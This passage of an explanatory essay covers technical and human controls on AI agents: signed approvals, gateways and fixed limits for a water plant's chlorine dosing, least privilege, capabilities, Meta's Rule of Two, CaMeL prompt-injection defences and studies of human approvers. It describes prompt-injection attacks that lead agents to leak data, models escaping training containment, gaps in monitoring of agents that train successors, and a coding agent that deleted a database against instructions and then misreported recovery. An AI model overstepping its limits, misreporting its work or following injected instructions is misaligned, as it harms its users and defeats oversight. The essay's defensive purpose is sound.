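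The gym assistant would be in class 0, or class 1 if it had found a flaw in software that many gyms used. The owner would have let it act alone, and the stranger would still have lost a place on the waiting list. That may be unfair to the stranger, but it is a reasonable result for a rule meant to prevent serious harm.

The boundaries between the scores depend on judgment. An owner could test them by asking two teams to rate the same agents separately. A harder test would be to show reviewers the permissions that agents had in past incidents, without telling them what happened, and see whether the agents that did the most damage get the highest scores.

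### An agent that trains its successor

The method gives a less definite answer for an agent inside an AI company. Suppose the agent writes training code, generates training data, builds tests for the new model and summarises the results for the managers who decide whether to release it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, states that agents at leading companies already do all these kinds of work.

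The worst credible case combines a harmful change to the training with a test that fails to detect it. The new model would inherit the fault and might then help train the next one. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation is more capable than the last and has the same fault or a worse one.

Spread scores 3 because the fault passes to later systems. The number of people affected also scores 3 because millions may use the new model. Reversibility scores 2 because the company could retrain the model but could not undo what the model had already done. Speed scores 3 even though training takes weeks or months, because this factor compares how fast the harm happens with how soon people would notice it. If the tests are faulty too, nobody may notice before release.

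The main difficulty is scoring severity. If the worst outcome is a model that helps somebody kill people, severity scores 3 and the agent is in class 5. If it is an unreliable product that costs customers a little money, severity scores 1 and the agent is in class 3. Nobody can calculate the most harmful thing a future model might do the way an engineer can calculate the largest dose a pump can deliver. Even class 3, though, would require a person to approve each action that could contribute to the harm.

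Companies are a long way from that. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Agents led 26 per cent of its AI research and development that month, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50. That implies a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million.

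Reading 1 per cent of the lower total, or 500,000 transcripts a week, would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per transcript. Review would also slow the work, and Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions already spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for people.

A more practical ceiling would apply only to the few decisions whose effects are severe or hard to reverse. Pistillo and colleagues list starting an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. People still make these decisions, although the companies expect agents to be developing their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. But managers who rely on an agent's summary to decide are in the same position as the plant operators who read one every morning.

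The company could also divide the job, so that an agent able to change the training could not access the tests. No single agent would then have the worst combination of permissions. Dividing the job would help less if both agents ran on the same model, because they might share a fault. The tests also aren't reliable enough to depend on. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

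### How agents differ from nuclear weapons

The engineers who locked nuclear weapons knew exactly which event they had to prevent, because a nuclear weapon does one thing. An agent that can run code is more complex, because it can use the same permission to repair a database, which its owner usually wants, or to break into one.

Nuclear weapons are also passive. People may try to get around a bomb's lock, but the bomb can't help them. An agent may itself look for a way through the barrier that contains it, and it may be more capable than anyone else who is trying. Sienicki and Sienicki attribute the concern about AI to a combination of properties that bombs lack, including the ability to work across fields, use external tools, carry out long sequences of actions and operate in many places at once.

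There are far fewer nuclear weapons to control than AI agents. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, roughly an eighth of the number of agents that Anthropic was running at once. A warhead also keeps much the same design for decades, so engineers have time to study it, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as something the company is still working towards. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

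A weapon can deter an enemy without being detonated, so its owner loses little by keeping it locked. An agent, however, is useful only while it acts. A company that blocks every action by default has to keep making exceptions to get any work done, and each exception is another possible path to something dangerous.

The weapons designers could identify a single path that every detonation had to use. Agents have no such path, but some of the equipment they control does. A chlorine pump has one purpose, can't search for ways around a valve, and delivers chlorine through an identifiable pipe. The nuclear methods therefore work much better for the pump than for the agent. They work badly for AI training, because almost anything in the process can affect the finished model.

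### Cutting the connection

An owner can limit an agent's reach without knowing its full extent. If the utility removes the cable between its office network and the plant, an agent in the office can't send commands directly to the plant, however skilled it is, even by exploiting flaws nobody has discovered.

OpenAI's response to the escapes follows this reasoning. In October it announced that it would no longer give its most advanced models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the other changes. The company's strongest models now test the containment continually. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model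 needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody orders the halt. An agent sending ten commands a second could send 350 more before it stopped, so the halt works best against slow harm or inside a barrier that is still holding. Because an agent's reach depends on its competence, it is sensible to test the containment with models, since the tests become more demanding as the models improve. But a model that finds a gap still has to report it, which is another reason to consider its inclinations as well as its skill.

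Physical limits are also easier to verify than software limits that an agent might defeat. If the agent could get past a program that keeps it within a narrow band of doses, the utility would again need 3 million clean actions from each new model. With a mechanical stop, an engineer can inspect the part and measure the greatest flow it allows, and that measurement still holds when the model improves.

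Removing credentials works similarly, provided the owner removes them from everywhere the agent can look. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, the models used credentials from outside their work environment. An agent's reach may include a password in an old configuration file, even though its access does not. The strong link in a nuclear weapon avoids this problem because the weapon doesn't store the signal that opens the link.

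Separating an agent from a system does not eliminate its reach if people act on its output. The utility can disconnect its scheduling agent from the plant, but a technician will still follow the schedule and turn off the pumps it lists. This is safer than a direct connection because the technician may notice something odd and works more slowly than the agent could.

A company that trains models sends the model itself across the gap when it releases it. OpenAI can train a model without internet access, but once it releases the model, customers will connect it to their email, their code and perhaps their chlorine pumps.

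## Technical means of withholding dangerous actions from agents

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit erased a live database belonging to SaaStr, an online community for software founders, though the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies disappeared, and the agent then falsely reported that nobody could restore them. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, traces the loss to the agent's credential, which worked on the live system as well as the test one.

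Telling the agent to leave the chlorine dose alone would be just as weak. If an agent is able to carry out a dangerous action, the utility needs something outside the model to block that action. The devices in nuclear weapons have software counterparts, though most are weaker.

### Software counterparts of the nuclear devices

| Nuclear principle | Nearest counterpart | What it stops | What it does not stop |
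|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate machines and networks | Direct commands to the plant | Effects through people who act on the agent's output |
| Incompatibility | A signed approval that the agent cannot produce | Invented or forged permission | An approver who signs a bad request |
| Inoperability | Credentials that expire, or that the owner revokes after a failed check | Further use of the agent's access | Damage the agent has already done |
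| Single path | An enforcement point with the only working credential | Commands that skip the checks | A second path that nobody noticed |
| Limited tries | Lockout after refused requests | A search for a request that gets through | A bad request that succeeds first time |

The barrier inside a nuclear weapon keeps stray energy away from the detonators. Similarly, the utility would put the plant's pump controls on a network that the agent cannot send anything to. The agent could still receive sensor readings through a data diode, a device whose hardware carries signals in only one direction. Some data diodes have a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so no command can travel back. But an agent that changes the dose needs some way to send commands to the pumps, just as a weapon needs a way to receive its arming signal.

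A strong link opens only for a pattern of pulses that a fire is very unlikely to produce. A language model can produce any text, including the word "approved" and the supervisor's name, so the approval for an agent's action has to be something the agent cannot work out. A digital signature meets this requirement. A signing program makes the signature by combining a message with the approver's private key, which is a large secret number. The matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not make a new one. For a common type of signature, the best publicly known attack with ordinary computers takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, or more than 10 billion billion years at a trillion steps a second.

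A signed approval resembles a PAL code more than a strong link's signal because it depends on a secret, the private key. If the approver keeps the key in a file that the agent can find, the agent can forge approvals without breaking the cryptography.

The weak link in a nuclear weapon melts whether or not anyone notices the fire. Revoking a credential is less dependable, because a monitor has to detect a problem and the message has to get through. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that ending an agent's task may leave a valid token, or temporary credential, with another service. Revoking the credential does not stop work already under way, so responders have to end the task as well. Expiry is closer to the weak link because access ends unless somebody renews it. If revocation failed completely, an agent that changed the dose every five minutes could make about three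 more changes with a 15-minute token, and 288 with a token that lasted a day.

An enforcement point is a program or device outside the model that checks each proposed action and either carries it out or refuses. For example, to make an agent go through the enforcement point, a utility would give the enforcement point the only credential that its pump accepts. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A check in the agent's harness covers only that agent, while a check at the pump also covers other agents and intruders.

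The hard part is finding all the other paths. A work order that shuts down the pump would bypass the check, so the utility would have to remove that connection or send it through the enforcement point too. What IMDA calls a computer use agent could open another path, because it works through the screen and can do whatever a person could do there. If an operator had left the plant's control software open on the agent's computer, the agent could click on it.

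Lockouts help against an agent that keeps rewording a refused request, though they are unnecessary against one that guesses at signatures, since guessing is hopeless. Suppose an approver accepts 1 in 100 bad requests, and each attempt is independent. An agent that tried 50 times would have about a 40 per cent chance of success, but a limit of three attempts would reduce that to about 3 per cent. The gateway should count refusals for each pump instead of each agent, because otherwise a new copy of the agent would start from zero. As with nuclear locks, an attacker could trigger the lockout on purpose, so the operators must be able to run the plant without the agent.

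### Least privilege and capabilities

Many of these ideas are older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for secure design. The best known is least privilege, giving every program and user only the access they need for the job. They also recommended requiring two keys for some actions, citing as one example the rule that two people must give the command to fire a nuclear weapon.

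The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe what can happen without least privilege. A company lets an agent write to any file so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. If the agent could write only to the files that updates change, it could not delete the logs, however the insider worded the request.

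Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse access by default and to check every attempt at access. The agencies warn about software that checks an agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over a component can exploit the old "allow" decision for as long as the software relies on it.

Least privilege removes only the access that a job does not need, so it does not limit how dangerous the remaining access can be. The dosing agent has to be able to change the dose, and that access alone may be enough to poison the town. The owner still has to decide whether to accept that danger.

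It is also hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, because the owner may not know in advance which tools a job will need. OpenAI suggests issuing short-lived credentials for a specific task and resource, then pausing for a new decision if the task needs more access. Its example is an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount might be within the agent's limits, but nobody had authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

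Capability-based security builds the limits on an agent's access into its credentials. In this field, "capability" refers to an unforgeable token that identifies a particular resource and lets its holder use that resource in a particular way, not to how able a system is.

The programmer Norm Hardy explained the advantage of capabilities in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. The compiler could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it to save some output and named a file in that folder that held billing records. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. If users had to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, this user could not have supplied one for the billing file.

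AI agents are easily confused deputies, because they take requests from many people and documents but act with their own permissions. The utility could give its scheduling agent a capability to book a repair on filter 3 this week, instead of an account on the maintenance system. The agent could then pass a helper a narrower version that covers only Tuesday. Anyone who copies a capability that is just a string of characters can still use it, and an agent with several legitimate capabilities might still combine them harmfully.

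### A signed change to the chlorine dose

The following design for the water utility is an illustration with invented figures, and nobody has tested it on a real plant. Suppose 200,000 litres of water pass through the plant each hour. Pump 2 adds 4 litres an hour of a solution that contains 100,000 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The dose is

pump rate × solution strength ÷ water flow = 4 × 100,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2 mg per litre.

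The agent detects that chlorine is running low at the far end of the town's pipes. It proposes raising the pump rate to 4.4 litres an hour, for a dose of 2.2 mg per litre. It sends the proposal to a gateway, which is the enforcement point for the pump. The agent has no credential for the pump itself.

The gateway reads the plant's instruments and shows the supervisor the current rate, the proposed rate, the water flow and the resulting dose. The agent must not write this summary, or the supervisor could read about one change and approve another. If the supervisor agrees, a separate device signs the approval. The device holds the private key and is on a network the agent cannot reach.

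| Part of the approval | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Set pump 2 to 4.4 litres an hour at 14:10 | Using the approval for a different pump, rate or time |
| State of the plant | Pump 2 at 4 litres an hour; water flow 200,000 litres an hour, give or take 5 per cent | Making the change after conditions have shifted |
| Expiry time | 14:15 | Saving the approval for later |
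| One-time number | A long random number | Using the same approval twice |

UT Austin teaches a very similar design, using the example of an agent that publishes a quiz for students. Each approval covers "one exact effect", expires after 15 minutes and contains a number that the system accepts only once.

At 14:10 the gateway makes five checks:

1. The signature belongs to somebody entitled to approve dose changes.
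2. The approval has not expired.
3. Its one-time number is new.
4. The plant still matches the state that the supervisor signed.
5. The resulting dose is between 1 and 3 mg per litre, a range that no approval can override.

If everything passes, the gateway records the number as used and then sends the command with its own credential. If it moved the pump first and crashed before recording the number, the approval would still look unused after a restart and could be used again. Because the gateway records the number first, a crash can waste a good approval, but the supervisor can sign another.

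Afterwards the gateway reads the pump's actual rate and stores it with the approval. The utility should not rely on the agent's account of what happened, as the false report about SaaStr's database shows.

The gateway fails closed, meaning that it refuses the action if a check fails or cannot be completed. It then leaves the pump at the last approved rate and alerts an operator. UT Austin recommends returning the reason for the refusal, the state the system observed and a new proposal for a person to review. The gateway should never treat an approver's absence as permission.

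Failing closed is harder for a chlorine pump than for a bomb, because a bomb is safe as long as it does not explode, while no pump setting is safe in every condition. If a storm muddies the river, the last approved rate may leave too little chlorine in the water. The operators therefore need a manual control, preferably a panel in the pump room with no network connection, so that it does not give the agent another way to control the pump.

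### If the plant changes after approval

Suppose the supervisor signs the approval at 14:00, and six minutes later the operators take a filter out of service for cleaning. The flow falls to 150,000 litres an hour. At 4.4 litres an hour, the pump would now deliver a dose of 2.93 mg per litre, a third more than the supervisor approved. The signature is valid, the approval has not expired, its number has not been used before, and the dose is within the fixed limits. The gateway refuses the change only because it compares the current flow with the flow recorded in the approval.

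The utility has to choose how closely the two must match. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, a dose that the supervisor approved at 2.2 could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 2.3. A much tighter tolerance might make the gateway keep refusing sensible changes, because the flow is never perfectly steady.

The flow could also fall a minute after the pump changes, when the gateway has finished its checks, so a single approval is not enough. The pump's own controller has to keep recalculating the dose and reduce the rate when the flow drops. If a worn meter gives the wrong flow, the supervisor and the gateway will both rely on that reading, so an agent that can postpone the meter's calibration has some influence over the approval.

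### If the agent splits the change into small steps

The utility probably wouldn't want a signature for every tiny adjustment. Suppose it lets the agent change the pump rate by up to 5 per cent without one. The agent could then raise the rate from 4 to 4.4 litres an hour with two increases of 4.9 per cent. An agent that responded to each low reading with a small increase would do this without trying to avoid the rule.

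The gateway can prevent this by measuring every change from the last signed rate. If that rate is 4 litres an hour, unsigned changes have to keep it between 3.8 and 4.2, and the gateway blocks the second increase. Where two pumps feed the same pipe, the gateway has to apply the limit to their combined dose, or the agent could divide the increase between them.

A supervisor might still approve many increases in a row that each look reasonable. The fixed limit would eventually stop the increases, but the approval screen should also show how much the dose has changed since the start of the shift.

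Within the narrow band, the agent acts alone, and outside it a person decides, whichever model the utility uses.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Signed approvals block a bad action at the last moment. Other methods try to keep attackers from steering the agent at all. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) treats this as an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks, Meta says, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

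- It can process material from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant with all three properties. A spam message contains instructions to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person check each message before it goes out. An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. It might research something on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

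At the utility, an agent that reads suppliers' emails, has access to the control system and can change the dose would need supervision. If it stopped reading the emails, the rule would let it change the dose unsupervised. This restriction is reasonable protection against prompt injection, but Model B would still make its own mistakes, and the rule sets no limit on the dose. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

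### CaMeL

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted material. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind developed from this idea. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the system after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress.

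Suppose the supervisor asks an agent to find a supplier's email and record the strength of the latest chlorine delivery. In CaMeL, a planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the strength and saves it. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and returns the figure. If the email also contains an instruction to raise the dose, the pump is unaffected because the program has no step that changes it.

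An attacker could still put a false figure in the email. If that figure led the utility to record the solution at half its real strength, a later calculation would double the dose. CaMeL can guard against this by labelling each piece of data with its origin and checking the labels before a tool uses the data. The utility would have to write the policy for these checks, such as a rule that no figure from an email may affect dosing.

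### What CaMeL costs

An agent that must plan in advance cannot easily change course when it finds something unexpected, so it completes fewer tasks. DeepMind tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. An agent using CaMeL completed 77 per cent of them, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without it.

Later tests mostly found a larger loss of performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave 112 industrial tasks to teams of agents running on five different models. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Stronger models seem to plan ahead better, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

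*SecureClaw* (2026) compares the defence it proposes with an adapted version of CaMeL. The adapted CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison, and the adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

CaMeL's data policies can further reduce the share of tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning them on halved CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL is even harder to apply to agents that work by clicking and typing on a computer screen, because the planner has to anticipate every pop-up and error message. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted it for such agents, but their version kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also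 disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click on it while following its plan correctly.

These comparisons may make defences like CaMeL look worse than they are. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that tests usually count a task as failed if the defence blocks a step, even if a person could have approved that step. An unprotected agent gets full credit for the same step, though in practice many products would make it ask for approval too.

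Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the approvals that agents would need. Tracking the origin of data cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks, because the agent had to ask only when it could not show that an action complied with the policy. They also built an agent that considers the policies when it plans. If a trustworthy email contains ten jobs, for example, the agent can ask a person to vouch for the email once instead of asking them to approve each job. This agent reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an existing defence. Technical limits can therefore allow an agent more autonomy, although the researchers assumed that people would approve every blocked step in a successful task.

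### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together, even if each agent follows its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records from a database in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trustworthy and sent the data to the outside address.

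The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, and none succeeded. The fix lowered the share of tasks completed in the industrial tests by another 3.2 percentage points. But one of the models had resisted every attack without a defence, and the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to a model might do better.

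Garby and colleagues found other leaks in the way CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program starts with a note that a customer is rich, and changes the note if the bank balance turns out to be low. CaMeL labels the note as secret only if the program changes it, so when the balance is high, the note stays unlabelled and an attacker who reads it can infer that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that it tracks such flows correctly. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. The proof covers only how information moves through the program, so it does not guarantee that every attack will fail.

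CaMeL's most important limitation for dangerous equipment is that it relies on the planning model to choose safe actions. It protects the plan from outsiders but does not stop the planner from choosing a harmful action by mistake or because it pursues the wrong goal. By contrast, the gateway at the water plant would block an unsigned change outside the narrow band, whoever or whatever proposed it.

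### Proposed standards

Agents and gateways from different suppliers can work together only if they use a common format for approvals. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners already recommend many of the relevant controls. They advise organisations to sign authorised commands, issue credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and prevent agents from changing their own privileges. This advice is general and does not specify a format.

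The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Several proposals that go into more detail are Internet-Drafts, working documents that people submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. The drafts described here come from individuals and have no official standing.

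*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes two separate barriers. A protected system first decides whether to authorise an exact action. A device at the point where the action would take effect then rechecks the authorisation immediately before letting the action through. Copying the authorisation is not enough to use it, and a network failure or timeout must never count as permission. At the water plant, the supervisor's signing system would roughly correspond to the first barrier and the gateway to the second. Das would count a firewall or a safety filter as the final barrier only if the action was technically impossible without its approval.

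In *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, Munoz (2026) focuses on keeping evidence of decisions. Before an agent acts, the system would create a signed record of the decision, tied to the exact content of the request. If the system recorded both the request it authorised and the one it sent, an auditor could later compare them. The auditor could also check that an agent had not given a helper more authority than it had itself. The record does not block anything, so the utility would still need a gateway.

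OpenAI's guide cites another individual draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman and colleagues, and notes that the draft is not an IETF standard. A company that builds on any of these drafts may have to change its system later.

### If somebody can forge the signature

All signed approvals depend on the cryptography behind them. The most common signatures rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them and work out the private key from the public one. Someone might also find a faster method that works on ordinary computers.

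In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first post-quantum standards, which specify algorithms designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

If the gateway still relied on an older algorithm, an attacker who broke it could forge the supervisor's signature. A short expiry time would not help, because the attacker could write a new approval with the current time and plant state. Old records would also become less reliable as evidence of who had approved what.

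The US standards include post-quantum signatures, so the utility could switch to those. During the switch, it could require both kinds of signature on each approval, so a forger would have to break both. Switching is easier if the gateway's designers have made the algorithm replaceable, which matters because equipment in a water plant can stay in service for decades.

A model skilled at breaking cryptography could also forge the supervisor's signature and take actions that would otherwise need the supervisor's approval. But the gateway's fixed limits do not depend on a signature, so even a perfect forgery could not raise the dose above 3 mg per litre.

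## Does human authorisation work in practice?

A valid signature on a dose change shows only that somebody used the supervisor's key, not that the supervisor read the proposal or would have noticed a mistake in it. If supervisors sign whatever appears on the screen, requiring a signature delays dose changes and gives the utility somebody to blame, but it doesn't make the town safer.

Every approval scheme relies on the approver using some judgment. Most recent evidence on how much judgment approvers use comes from software work, where agents already ask for permission many times a day.

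### Approval by habit

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

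Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI model checks each command instead of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

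Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. People may do better in their own work than the testers did, since the testers would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

People outside the software industry also approve many of the actions an AI agent proposes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40 per cent of the time.

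### Experience with agents and experience with the work

People supervise agents differently as they get used to them. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had partly replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in. That can work well for code, which people can usually restore, but it is too late for an operator to step in once a bad dose has left the plant.

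Experience with agents doesn't seem to make people better at finding mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but these groups had only seven and six people. Frequent users of agents did no better than occasional ones.

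Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks. Time spent was a better indicator of success. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal and discount evidence against it, affects experts too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors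 in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others.

In an older experiment that found a larger effect, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced readers got 82 per cent right when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and a good agent would build trust the same way in its first months at a water plant.

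The effort required to refuse also affects people's decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. If a supervisor at the utility can approve a dose with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, they will probably approve some doses they would otherwise have refused. IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions whether the person approves or rejects, which would make the effort more equal.

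### What the approver sees

Many approvers never see the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any code.

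Sometimes the danger in a request lies in the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient and the tool are both allowed.

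Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
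| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. Bad requests were also far more common in the study than they would be at work.

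### A thousand actions a day

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. The utility could have a person approve all of them or only the 10 most hazardous. The first three review times below are the average from Yan's study and the times for the plainest and best screens in the Hossain study. Five minutes would give the approver time to check an instrument or call the plant.

| Time per action | Approving all 1,000 | Approving 10 |
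|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 2.2 hours | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 16 seconds | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 33 seconds | 9.2 hours | 5 minutes 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 50 minutes |

Approving every request at five minutes each would take more than ten people working eight-hour days. The utility would probably assign just one, who would spend a few seconds on each request and soon stop reading them.

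Approving only ten actions means that nobody checks the other 990, so the choice depends on how well the utility can pick the ten. Suppose careful review catches 70 per cent of bad actions, slightly less than with the best screen above, and hurried review catches 13.6 per cent, as in Anthropic's experiment. If a fraction *f* of the seriously bad actions are among the ten, careful review of the ten catches more whenever

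0.7 × *f* > 0.136, which means *f* > 0.19.

The shorter list would therefore be safer as long as the utility's hazard ratings picked out more than about one in five of the seriously bad actions. Reasonably good ratings should pick out many more than that. The fixed limits and automatic checks still have to deal with the ones the ratings miss.

Reviewing fewer actions also reduces the number of legitimate ones that are wrongly refused. With the best screen, people refused 14 per cent of legitimate requests. At that rate, an approver would wrongly refuse about 140 legitimate actions a day if they reviewed 1,000, but only one or two if they reviewed ten. The rate in practice would probably be lower, because the study's participants had reason to be suspicious of every request.

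### Two reviewers and one summary

If one reviewer misses 30 per cent of bad actions, it is tempting to add a second and multiply:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 per cent.

This is correct only if the reviewers' errors are independent, as with the strong links in a nuclear weapon. Now suppose both reviewers read the same AI-written summary, and in 20 per cent of bad actions the summary leaves out the fact that makes the action dangerous. Both reviewers then miss all of those. When the summary is adequate, each misses 12.5 per cent, so each still misses 30 per cent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). The probability that both miss a bad action is

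0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125,

or about 21 per cent, more than twice the figure for independent reviewers. Adding more people barely helps, because even a hundred of them would miss the 20 per cent that the summary hides.

The figures for the summary are invented, but the problem is realistic. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that the system that took an action may also write the explanation and validation that people use to judge it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display in that research raised their confidence more than their accuracy, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). Better presentation can therefore make matters worse if it mainly reassures people.

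Anthropic's experiment shows that even a person and a machine can share blind spots. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the model's.

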